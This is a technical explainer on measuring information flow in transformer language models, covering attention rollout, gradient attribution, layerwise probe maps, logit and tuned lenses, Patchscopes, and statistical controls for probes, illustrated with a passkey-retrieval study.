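*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two methods that use the attention weights the model computes instead of assuming equal attention. Both average the attention weights across heads in each layer, then mix the resulting matrix $A^{(l)}$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual stream.

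Attention rollout multiplies the mixed matrices from the bottom layer upwards:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \big(0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I\big)\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}.$$

Each entry sums all the paths between a token and a later state, weighting each path by the product of its edges. This is Xiao's second step with real attention weights and $\alpha$ set to 0.5. With equal attention in the 32-layer example, this $\alpha$ would put the average source 792 tokens back instead of 79.

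Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from one end to the other, so a path can carry no more than its smallest weight. In the "maple" example with equal attention, each of the two hops has a weight of 0.25 after mixing. Rollout gives "maple" 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the state at position 3, while flow gives it 25%. A long relay therefore fades much faster under rollout than under flow for the same attention weights.

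Abnar and Zuidema tested which of these numbers tracks influence by training a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the model's prediction. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, in the same order.

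These gains did not carry over to a larger pretrained model. When Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT on movie-review sentiment, none of the three measures correlated above 0.14 with the gradients. They also warn that both methods would favour early tokens in a model with a causal mask, because every position can attend to those tokens, and they recommend correcting for this first.

*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models with a causal mask. On a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout's mean average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. AtMan's developers ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt rollout to the task. They ruled out attention flow for large language models because the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's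 length.

Attention weights can mislead even without an attention sink, because they leave out most of what happens to the information. A head's output projection can discard part of what the head collected, two heads can cancel each other out, and the MLPs can amplify or transform what arrives. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" and "information flow" as properties of the rollout calculation rather than of the actual evolution of the hidden states.

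### Adding gradients

Gradients take the rest of the network into account, since they measure how much the output would change. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, combined them with attention weights in BERT, a 12-layer model in which every position can attend to every other. For each layer they scaled the attention weights from zero up to their real values and added up the gradients along the way:

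$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A}\,ds.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $s$ is the scaling factor and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. An attention edge gets a high score only if its weight is substantial and the output is sensitive to that weight.

The scores often differed from the attention weights. In one example, the separator token at the end of each sentence received a lot of attention but had little effect on the prediction. The highest scores went to links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other, which explain why the model judged the two sentences contradictory. When Hao and colleagues checked the scores by removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer, accuracy collapsed. Removing heads chosen by their average attention reduced accuracy less.

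They also used the scores to draw a tree of the most important edges in each layer and plotted the distances these edges covered. On a task about a single sentence, the distances grew steadily from layer to layer. On a task about pairs of sentences, the distances would not fit a single decay curve. They were short in the first two layers and again in layers 6 to 8, and longest in the top three, where the model compares the sentences.

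These distances are closer to hop lengths than to each layer's effective receptive field, the term Hao and colleagues use, because a short edge in layer 8 can pass on information that earlier layers brought from far away. Scaling the attention weights also puts the model in states it never reaches on its own, because the weights in a row no longer sum to one. A high score shows that an edge affected the model's answer but does not identify the information that moved along it, since the state at the source position may already combine several tokens.

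## Training a probe for every layer and position

Calculations from the mask and attention weights predict where information might be, and a probe map tests those predictions. Chen and colleagues' passkey study is a good worked example because it follows the usual procedure, and a few of its choices affect how much the results can prove.

### Choosing the label and fixing its position

The label has to vary from prompt to prompt and be impossible to guess from the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues used six words (apple, banana, cherry, grape, kiwi and lemon) equally often across 1,200 prompts. The filler consists of random but grammatical sentences such as "The dark roar tabulates event." If a probe predicts the right fruit from a block of filler, it must be using information from the passkey. Because each word is equally common, a probe with no information would be right one time in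 six.

Using only six labels makes the task easy for the probe, which needs at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits to choose among them. The model has to pick its answer from its whole vocabulary, so a state can hold enough information for the probe to succeed but not enough for the model to answer. More labels would make the test stricter but leave fewer examples of each. The words should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise some of them shift the text after them by one position, and a probe could use that shift to identify the word, especially near the fixed question at the end.

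The passkey is in block 6 in every prompt. If its position varied, the accuracy at block 20 would be an average over different distances from the passkey. But fixing the position means that each map covers only one source position. In ordinary text, researchers can align states by their role instead. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) records the state at the end of each reasoning step and locates the steps by pattern matching.

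The instructions can also affect the map. Chen and colleagues' prompt begins with an instruction to find and memorise important information. The causal mask prevents the question at the end from influencing the filler, but the opening instruction can influence it, even in the sliding-window runs, because every position can attend to block 0. Without that instruction, the model might be less likely to carry the passkey forward.

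### Recording the states

The next step is to run the frozen model on each prompt and save the residual stream after every layer. This takes a lot of storage. A state in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 numbers, so at two bytes per number, a text of 16,384 tokens produces 3.3 gigabytes, and 1,200 texts produce almost 4 terabytes. Chen and colleagues averaged the states in each block of 256 tokens, which reduces the total to about 15 gigabytes. With one classifier per cell, averaging also reduces the number of classifiers to train from 458,752 to 1,792.

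Averaging token states across a block can make information harder or easier to decode. If only one token in a 256-token block holds the passkey, its state makes up 1/256 of the average, and the probe may miss it. If every token holds a faint trace, the traces add up while unrelated differences between tokens partly cancel, so the probe may decode the passkey from the average even though it can't from any single token. To detect information being relayed through one particular token, such as a delimiter, a researcher needs to keep that token's state separate.

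This matters most at the end of the text, where only the final token's state directly determines the output token, but the average includes 255 other states. Chen and colleagues highlight the probe's accuracy on the last block in the last layer because it "directly determines the output token", but that accuracy is not the same as the model's accuracy at naming the passkey.

### Fitting the classifiers

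Before fitting a probe, the researcher divides the prompts into a training set and a test set, keeping all states from one prompt in the same set. Otherwise, when each prompt supplies several tokens or reasoning steps, the probe's test accuracy could depend on features of particular training prompts rather than on the label. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports accuracy on a held-out 20% of the data. Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy "across all samples" and do not mention a held-out set, so overfitting may have raised their figures.

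For each cell, a logistic classifier then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid h_n) + \lambda\,\lVert W_{\text{probe}}\rVert^2,$$

where $h_n$ is the state from prompt $n$, $y_n$ is its passkey, and $p$ is the softmax of the linear probe's scores. The second term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. It is needed because a six-way probe on Qwen2-7B has 21,510 parameters, far more than the number of prompts, and could otherwise fit almost any labels. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the probe misses faint signals. Its value has to come from the training prompts alone.

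Some coordinates of the residual stream vary much more than others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the variation between states. The penalty favours coordinates like these, whether or not they are related to the label. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes probes trained on standardised states, in which every coordinate has the same variance. Standardising removes the advantage of high-variance coordinates, but it also amplifies coordinates that contain mostly noise.

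Fitting a separate probe for each layer and position lets the researcher find the passkey even if different layers store it in different directions. The resulting map therefore shows where the information is, but not whether it is encoded the same way everywhere.

### The PowerAttention maps

Chen and colleagues first ran Qwen2-7B with its original weights under full attention, a sliding window and the PowerAttention mask. The model had been trained with full attention, so the maps for the other two show how it behaves under masks that were not used in its training.

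Under full attention, the early layers hold the passkey mainly in blocks close to block 6. The region where probes can decode it then grows forward layer by layer, and accuracy in the last cell is 1.00. Every later block could have attended to the passkey in layer 1, so the gradual spread comes from what the model learned. Chen and colleagues think heads collect the passkey from nearby positions that already hold it, although heads in later layers could produce much the same pattern by fetching it directly from farther away.

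With sliding windows, the decodable region advances at a steady rate, and accuracy in the last cell is 0.48, almost three times chance. The region advances in jumps with PowerAttention, whose mask allows the passkey to reach only blocks 7 to 10, 14, 22 and 38 after one layer. PowerAttention's accuracy in the last cell is 0.56.

The models then underwent continued pretraining and fine-tuning with the sparse masks. The PowerAttention map became sharper, and accuracy in the last cell rose by 44 points to 100%. The sliding-window model got worse, falling from 0.48 to 0.37.

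Chen and colleagues suspect that the sliding-window model overfitted during passkey training, in which the texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. But they point out that the model performs poorly even on the passkey task, and suggest that its restricted receptive field may be a more basic limit.

Reach alone cannot explain the limit, because the passkey needs only eight of the model's 28 layers to get to the last block. Information would have to be lost on the way. Chen and colleagues estimate from the model's retrieval failures that the signal falls almost to zero after about six sliding-window layers. This estimate fits the results after training, since the passkey needs only four hops under PowerAttention. It fits the earlier result of 0.48 less well, since a probe could still recover some information after eight hops. Training may have taught the sliding-window model to rely on nearby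 text and relay less information, but the maps do not test this.

### Reading a state as a prediction

A probe requires labelled prompts and can only answer the question its labels pose. The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U.$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns a state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores give the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the method for tasks in which every correct intermediate result is a token in the vocabulary, so its probability can be read directly.

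The logit lens is suitable for tracking a passkey at the end of the prompt. After "The pass key is", the next token should be the passkey, and the lens shows the layer at which it becomes the top prediction. The lens is much less suitable in the filler, where the model is predicting the next filler word. A state there could hold "apple" for later use without making "apple" a likely next token.

The lens also fails for some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The states in the middle of a model may use different directions from those at the end, and the unembedding matrix fits only the latter. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

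$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction at the same position, so it needs ordinary text but no labels. Its correction can change the layer at which a computation appears to happen. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30–0.36 with the tuned lens. The circuit that completes "best" with "worst" also became visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens. Anyone reporting the layer where information first appears therefore has to specify the readout method.

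The tuned lens does not solve the problem at filler positions, because there it learns to predict the next filler word. Barez and colleagues also warn that it can hide intermediate steps by jumping to the final answer, more than the logit lens does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the newer Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with an estimate of how small changes in a state affect the output. Its advantage may depend on the model. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

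Information can also affect a model without showing up in the logit lens or the tuned lens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. In one Llama model, a vector for naming capital cities produced the right answer 88% of the time, but each lens found that answer only 5.6% of the time. When a vocabulary lens finds no sign of some information, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

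### Letting the model describe a state

With Patchscopes, the model itself puts a state into words. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, take a state from one run and insert it into a second run on an "inspection prompt":

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the first run replaces the state at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the second. The function $f$ can convert the state between formats, but often leaves it unchanged.

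In one example, the first text is "Diana, Princess of Wales". The inspection prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. When the placeholder's state is replaced with the one from "Wales", the model continues with a description of whatever that state represents. Hussein and colleagues repeated this for each layer of a 40-layer model and found that the model usually identifies people, places and other named things within the first 20 layers.

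Patchscopes is most useful when there is no fixed list of possible answers. In Hussein and colleagues' comparison, Patchscopes beat trained probes in early layers on seven of eight tasks, but the probes did better in some later layers on four of the tasks. The scoring favoured Patchscopes because an answer counted as correct if it appeared after insertion at any target layer.

The model can also supply information that the inserted state lacks. If a state from "Spain" goes into a prompt about a country's largest city and the model outputs "Madrid", the state may have held only the country. For a passkey, the inspection prompt should therefore elicit the word itself. Covering the whole passkey grid would take over two million generations, one for each of 1,792 cells in 1,200 prompts. Block averages are also a poor choice for insertion, because the model never produces such states itself. Probes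 are therefore a better way to map the grid, with Patchscopes used on a few individual tokens.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model specifically to describe a state in text and another to reconstruct the state from that text. Good reconstruction means the text preserved much of the state, but this approach requires training two extra models.

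### Applying one probe to other cells

A researcher can check whether two cells store information in the same format by training a probe at one and testing it at the other without retraining. If a probe trained at block 20 also predicts the passkey correctly at block 40, the two blocks must represent it in similar directions, as one would expect if attention had copied it along. If that probe fails at block 40 but one trained there succeeds, block 40 contains the information in a different format.

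Belrose and colleagues did this across layers with the tuned lens. They defined the transfer penalty as the extra prediction error when a lens trained for one layer is used on another:

$$\text{penalty}(\ell \to \ell') = \text{loss of lens } \ell \text{ on layer } \ell' - \text{loss of lens } \ell \text{ on layer } \ell.$$

In Pythia 12B, the penalty for using one layer's lens on another was generally small between neighbouring layers and larger where the variation between states had a different structure. Lenses from layers with the outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than the other way round. So a probe may fail to transfer partly because of general differences between layers. Standardising the states separately at each layer and position removes differences in average and scale, but not a rotation.

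A probe's transfer between positions does not show which route the information took. Blocks 20 and 40 could share a format because one copied the passkey from the other, or because both copied it directly from block 6.

### Reading a probe map

A map is easier to interpret if one first marks when each block becomes decodable. For block $b$, this is

$$\ell^*(b) = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{Acc}(l,b) \geq \tau\,\},$$

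where $\tau$ is a threshold above the controls. The points form a line, or front, that can be compared with the earliest layers the mask allows. In the sliding-window example, the passkey can reach block 30 after layer 3. If it becomes decodable there only after layer 6, the front has moved at an average of four blocks per layer instead of the maximum of eight. A stricter threshold delays the front, especially where the signal weakens with distance, so it is worth trying more than one.

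The first layer from which a probe can decode information can be far from the layer where the probe is most accurate. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured the gain in accuracy from each layer to the next in BERT models for seven languages. When their probes predicted the position of a word's grammatical parent, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1. The information is easiest to read at the peak, but it arrives or becomes readable where the gain is largest. The order of tasks varied between models, however.

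The way the share of decodable positions grows with depth helps distinguish possible mechanisms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out what probes should find when a model follows a series of rearrangements of a few objects. If each layer handles one more rearrangement, the share of positions where a probe can decode the result grows linearly with depth. If each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, the share doubles with each layer. If the model combines all the rearrangements in parallel, every position becomes decodable after a fixed number of layers. In models trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements, accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if layers combine neighbouring groups. This rules out some explanations, but they stress that matching a predicted pattern does not prove that the model uses that algorithm.

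The same shapes can appear when the model only has to move information, because attention masks differ in how fast they let it spread. If the front stays still for three layers and then jumps ten blocks, the layer where it jumps probably either contains the heads that move the information or first makes it readable to a linear probe.

Gaps are cells with low accuracy between cells with high accuracy. Under PowerAttention, some gaps result from the mask, which lets the passkey reach block 38 before block 37. Under full attention, a large gap suggests that a later position received the information directly from the source, but the blocks in between may hold it in a form the probe cannot decode.

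In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a case in which information appears mainly at the end of the prompt. Their texts describe objects being put into, removed from and moved between seven boxes, and then ask about one box. At the last token of the prompt in CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, against a chance level of about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%. The researchers also could not decode the updated contents of a box from the sentence that changed them. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once the prompt specifies the box. The passkey prompt, by contrast, specifies from the start what to look for, which may be one reason why so much of the filler comes to hold the passkey.

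Probe accuracy may fall again in later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a position's own token is easiest for a probe to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the model. Accuracy does not always decline, however. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, accuracy for hidden grammatical variables levels off by the middle layer, and the information remains decodable in later layers. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures the decline as the difference between a probe's best accuracy in any layer and its accuracy in the last layer.

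A drop in a probe's accuracy at later layers means that those layers have cancelled the information, hidden it among larger signals or changed its format. Applying a probe from an earlier layer to the later one can help detect a change of format. A relay position can lose the information without harm if the next position has already received it. Suppose block 14 seems to be the relay for block 22, but the passkey stops being decodable from block 14 after layer 4 and becomes decodable from block 22 only after layer 7. Attention in layer 7 reads the states from the end of layer 6, where the probe no longer finds the passkey in block 14. Either block 22 received the passkey earlier in a form the probe missed, or block 14 still holds it in a form the probe misses, or the passkey came from somewhere else.

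## Checking that a probe's reading is real

A probe can score well at a cell that holds no information about the passkey, or fail at a cell that does. Chen and colleagues' design, with 1,200 prompts, six passkeys and 1,792 probes, is a useful example for explaining both errors and how to check for them.

### Overfitting

A state in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 coordinates, about three times the number of prompts. Write the 1,200 states from one cell as the rows of a matrix $H$, and the labels as a table $Y$ with a 1 in the column of each prompt's passkey and 0 elsewhere. Unless one state happens to be a weighted sum of the others, the equation

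$$H\,W_{\text{probe}}^{\top} = Y$$

has an exact solution for any $Y$ at all. A probe with those weights names the right fruit in every prompt, even in block 0, where the model has yet to read the passkey. It would do equally well if someone had assigned the fruits by rolling a die. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a cell holds the passkey.

A probe's accuracy on new prompts is evidence that its reading is real. With only 1,200 prompts, a researcher can make the best use of them with five-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the prompts into five sets of 240, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every set has been the test set once.

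Chen and colleagues don't describe a held-out set. An unrestricted probe would reach a training accuracy of 1.00 in practically every cell, so their sliding-window accuracies of 0.48 and 0.37 must come from either testing on separate prompts or restricting the probes strongly, for instance with a heavy penalty on large weights. If they tested restricted probes on the prompts they were trained on, one in six would be the wrong baseline for a figure like 0.37, because such probes score above one in six even at an empty cell.

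### The best of 1,792 empty cells

Held-out accuracy also varies by luck. A probe with no information gets each of $n$ test prompts right with probability 1/6, so its accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}}{n}},$$

which is 1.1 percentage points for 1,200 test prompts and 2.4 for a single test set of 240.

That is small for one cell, but if all 1,792 cells were empty, the highest score among them would be about 0.20 with 1,200 test prompts and about 0.25 with 240. About 90 of them would count as decodable at the usual 5% significance level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of cells, which raises the threshold to about 0.21 for 1,200 test prompts and 0.27 for 240.

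*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that skipped this correction. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. It correlates components of the model's states with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds significant correlations for some combinations of layer and component.

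In a probe map, false positives are also likely to form streaks. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a block's states after layers 12 and 13 are usually similar, and a probe that is lucky at one will probably be lucky at the other. A streak looks more convincing than scattered dots. A threshold that allows for this comes from shuffling the labels across prompts, refitting all 1,792 probes with the same shuffled labels, and noting the best accuracy anywhere on the map. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value for a cell in the real map is

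$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose best accuracy is at least the cell's}}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the general form of this formula. With 20 shuffles, a cell whose score exceeds all 20 maxima has a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%, already corrected for testing 1,792 cells. The shuffles require 35,840 extra classifier fits but no further runs of the language model.

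### Cells that must be empty

In the 64-block sliding-window example, the mask prevents information about the passkey from reaching 343 cells, 168 before the passkey and 175 beyond its reach. These cells can serve as another control.

The cells before the passkey test the prompts and the train/test split. If probes beat chance there, the filler differs systematically between passkeys, or test prompts have leaked into the training set. The cells beyond the passkey's reach also test the attention code. For example, if the attention window were one block too wide, the passkey could reach block 15 after layer 1, when it should get no further than block 14. Block 63 before layer 8 is particularly useful because it contains the fixed question. If passkeys had different numbers of tokens, probes could tell them apart there as early as the first layer.

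These cells can also be used to measure the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.185, roughly the 5% level for a single cell with 1,200 test prompts, about 17 of the 343 should pass by chance. If 60 pass, either there is a leak or the calculated standard error is too small. If none passes a stricter threshold, the true rate at that threshold is probably below 3/343, or 0.9%. In that case, there would be at most about 13 false positives among the other 1,449 cells. This bound treats the cells as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

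The counts are correct only if the stated position of the passkey is correct. Chen and colleagues place it 10% of the way into the text, in block 6, but their prompt template has only about 1,000 tokens of filler before it, which would put it near block 4. In that case, 112 cells come before the passkey and 189 are beyond its reach, and high accuracy in blocks 4 and 5 would not be suspicious.

Accuracy well below chance is also a warning sign. Suppose a researcher inserts each of the six fruits into the same 200 filler texts. At positions before the passkey, all six versions of a text produce identical states. If five versions are in the training set and one is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the five will tend to pick one of their labels, all of which are wrong for the sixth. Keeping related prompts on the same side of the split prevents this. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026)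 split their data this way in *Inside the Loop*, a study of transformers that reuse their layers, so that no puzzle appears on both sides.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy on held-out data can reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify each word from its hidden state and output the tag that word usually had in the training data. It would then score well even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

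Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

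On the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed the accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't improve selectivity.

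Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may account for its higher accuracy.

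Their control doesn't work for passkeys because the label is the word itself. Giving each fruit a random label only renames the six classes, so the control would be as easy as the real task, and selectivity would be zero even where the passkey is perfectly decodable. The researcher has to shuffle the labels across prompts instead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, also argues that such controls don't suit its design.

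*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compared shuffled and real labels using a three-way probe on 13 models. Accuracy averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one-in-three chance level, and was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real ones. Chance isn't always one divided by the number of classes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the shuffled controls for three tasks settled at about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18, which is what a probe could achieve from position alone. But almost any probe trained on shuffled labels falls to its baseline on held-out prompts, however much it can memorise. For the passkey map, selectivity is therefore just accuracy minus about 0.17. The control can reveal a faulty split or a wrong baseline, but not an overly powerful probe.

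A probe shared between positions needs a further control, since it could score well by recognising a state's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell those states apart. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the second control. Chen and colleagues fit a separate probe to each cell, so only the second control applies to their map.

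*Excess Separability* (2026) adds the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the text. For the passkey map, this classifier could use only the words in a block. If it beats chance on filler, the text itself contains information about the passkey.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are artificial. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always gets the same random tag, so the best solution is just to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other experiments suggested the opposite.

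### Measuring how hard the label is to learn

Probes at two cells can both reach 100% accuracy even if one needs 50 prompts and the other needs 600. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that captures this difference. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the states. If the states reveal the labels in a simple way, few bits are enough.

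Their online code needs only an ordinary probe. The sender transmits the first $n_1$ labels without any help from the states, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{batch } b}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}.$$

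Here $m$ is the number of batches, $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the state and label of prompt $j$, and $p_{b-1}$ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on every batch before batch $b$.

Sending 1,200 passkeys without a probe takes $1{,}200 \times \log_2 6 \approx 3{,}102$ bits. Suppose that at one cell, a probe trained on 75 prompts already gives the right fruit a probability of 0.9. The total is then about 365 bits. If the probe at another cell is no better than guessing until it has been trained on 600 prompts, and then reaches 0.9, the total is about 1,642 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate. At an empty cell, the total is usually slightly more than 3,102 bits, because a probe trained on noise gives some wrong answers a high probability.

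Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe that has two hidden layers. The table gives their results on ELMo, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

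At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was far longer. Accuracy was misleading in this way in eight of the ten probe settings tested, while code length never was. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length did not.

### Comparing with an untrained model

A probe may recover a label from a trained model's states only because any network with that architecture, even an untrained one, would preserve the information. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on an untrained recurrent network came within three percentage points of their best trained model on part-of-speech tags. Probes on the untrained network also beat those on every trained one at identifying a neighbouring word. With 1% of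 the probe's training data, however, tagging accuracy for the untrained network fell below that of choosing each word's most frequent tag.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison a significance test by fitting the same probes to 100 randomly re-initialised copies of a model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only at the middle layers. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports a more favourable case, in which probes on re-initialised models still beat chance but kept only about 40% of their accuracy.

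This comparison is important for passkey maps because untrained attention spreads its weight roughly evenly over the window. Every layer of an untrained sliding-window model therefore mixes a little of "apple" into later positions, and a sensitive probe might find it advancing at exactly the speed the mask allows. So an advancing front doesn't by itself show that training taught the model to relay information. If the trained and untrained maps look the same, the passkey is decodable at those cells, but not because of training.

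### Information that a probe misses

A probe at chance is only weak evidence of absence, as *Excess Separability* points out.

Information may be stored in a nonlinear format, which a linear probe can miss. The format can also change from prompt to prompt, even within one cell. If "apple" moves the state in one direction after some filler and in the opposite direction after other filler, the two shifts can cancel out for a linear probe. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, after tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers identified a word's grammatical parent 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than a simpler bilinear probe (91.0%). A probe with a hidden layer can also confirm a negative result. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored only 0.560 on a two-way question about nesting depth, and a probe with a hidden layer did no better, at 0.525.

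Block averaging is a bigger risk in the passkey map. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging 256 tokens divides it by $\sqrt{256} = 16$. The averaging also divides a signal confined to one token by 256, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 16. If all 256 tokens share the signal, the ratio rises by the same factor.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which harmful content is a small part of a long text. One of its probes uses only the highest-scoring token for each of its heads, and another takes the maximum over averages of ten neighbouring tokens. In *SimpleStories*, plain averaging also did poorly, but softmax weighting often put most of the weight on one token. Picking the best of 256 tokens also makes a good result by chance more likely, so the control probes have to use the same rule.

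There may also be too few prompts. Five-fold cross-validation leaves 960 for training, or 160 per fruit, to find a direction among 3,584 dimensions. If accuracy is still rising between 480 and 960 training prompts, the map probably underestimates how far the passkey has spread. A researcher can find the weakest signal the probe detects by adding a small vector for each fruit to the states at an empty cell and increasing its size until the probe succeeds.

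### How a cell can gain information with depth

Accuracy at block 63 can rise from chance to 100% as the layers go by, although the network receives nothing new after the input. Let $Y$ be the passkey and $H^{(l)}$ the states at all positions after layer $l$. The next layer computes $H^{(l+1)}$ from $H^{(l)}$ alone, so by the data-processing inequality

$$I\big(Y;H^{(l+1)}\big) \le I\big(Y;H^{(l)}\big),$$

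where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. But a single position draws on all the positions it attends to. Its new state can't reveal more than those states did together, but it can reveal more than its own previous state did. In the sliding-window example, the embeddings as a whole contain all $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits about the passkey. Block 63 has none of them until layer 8, when attention can first bring them in.

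Under full attention, mutual information is of little use for describing a map. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. In principle, the last state therefore identifies the whole prompt, including the passkey, even in a randomly initialized network. Their algorithm for recovering the text needs the states at every position in a layer, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

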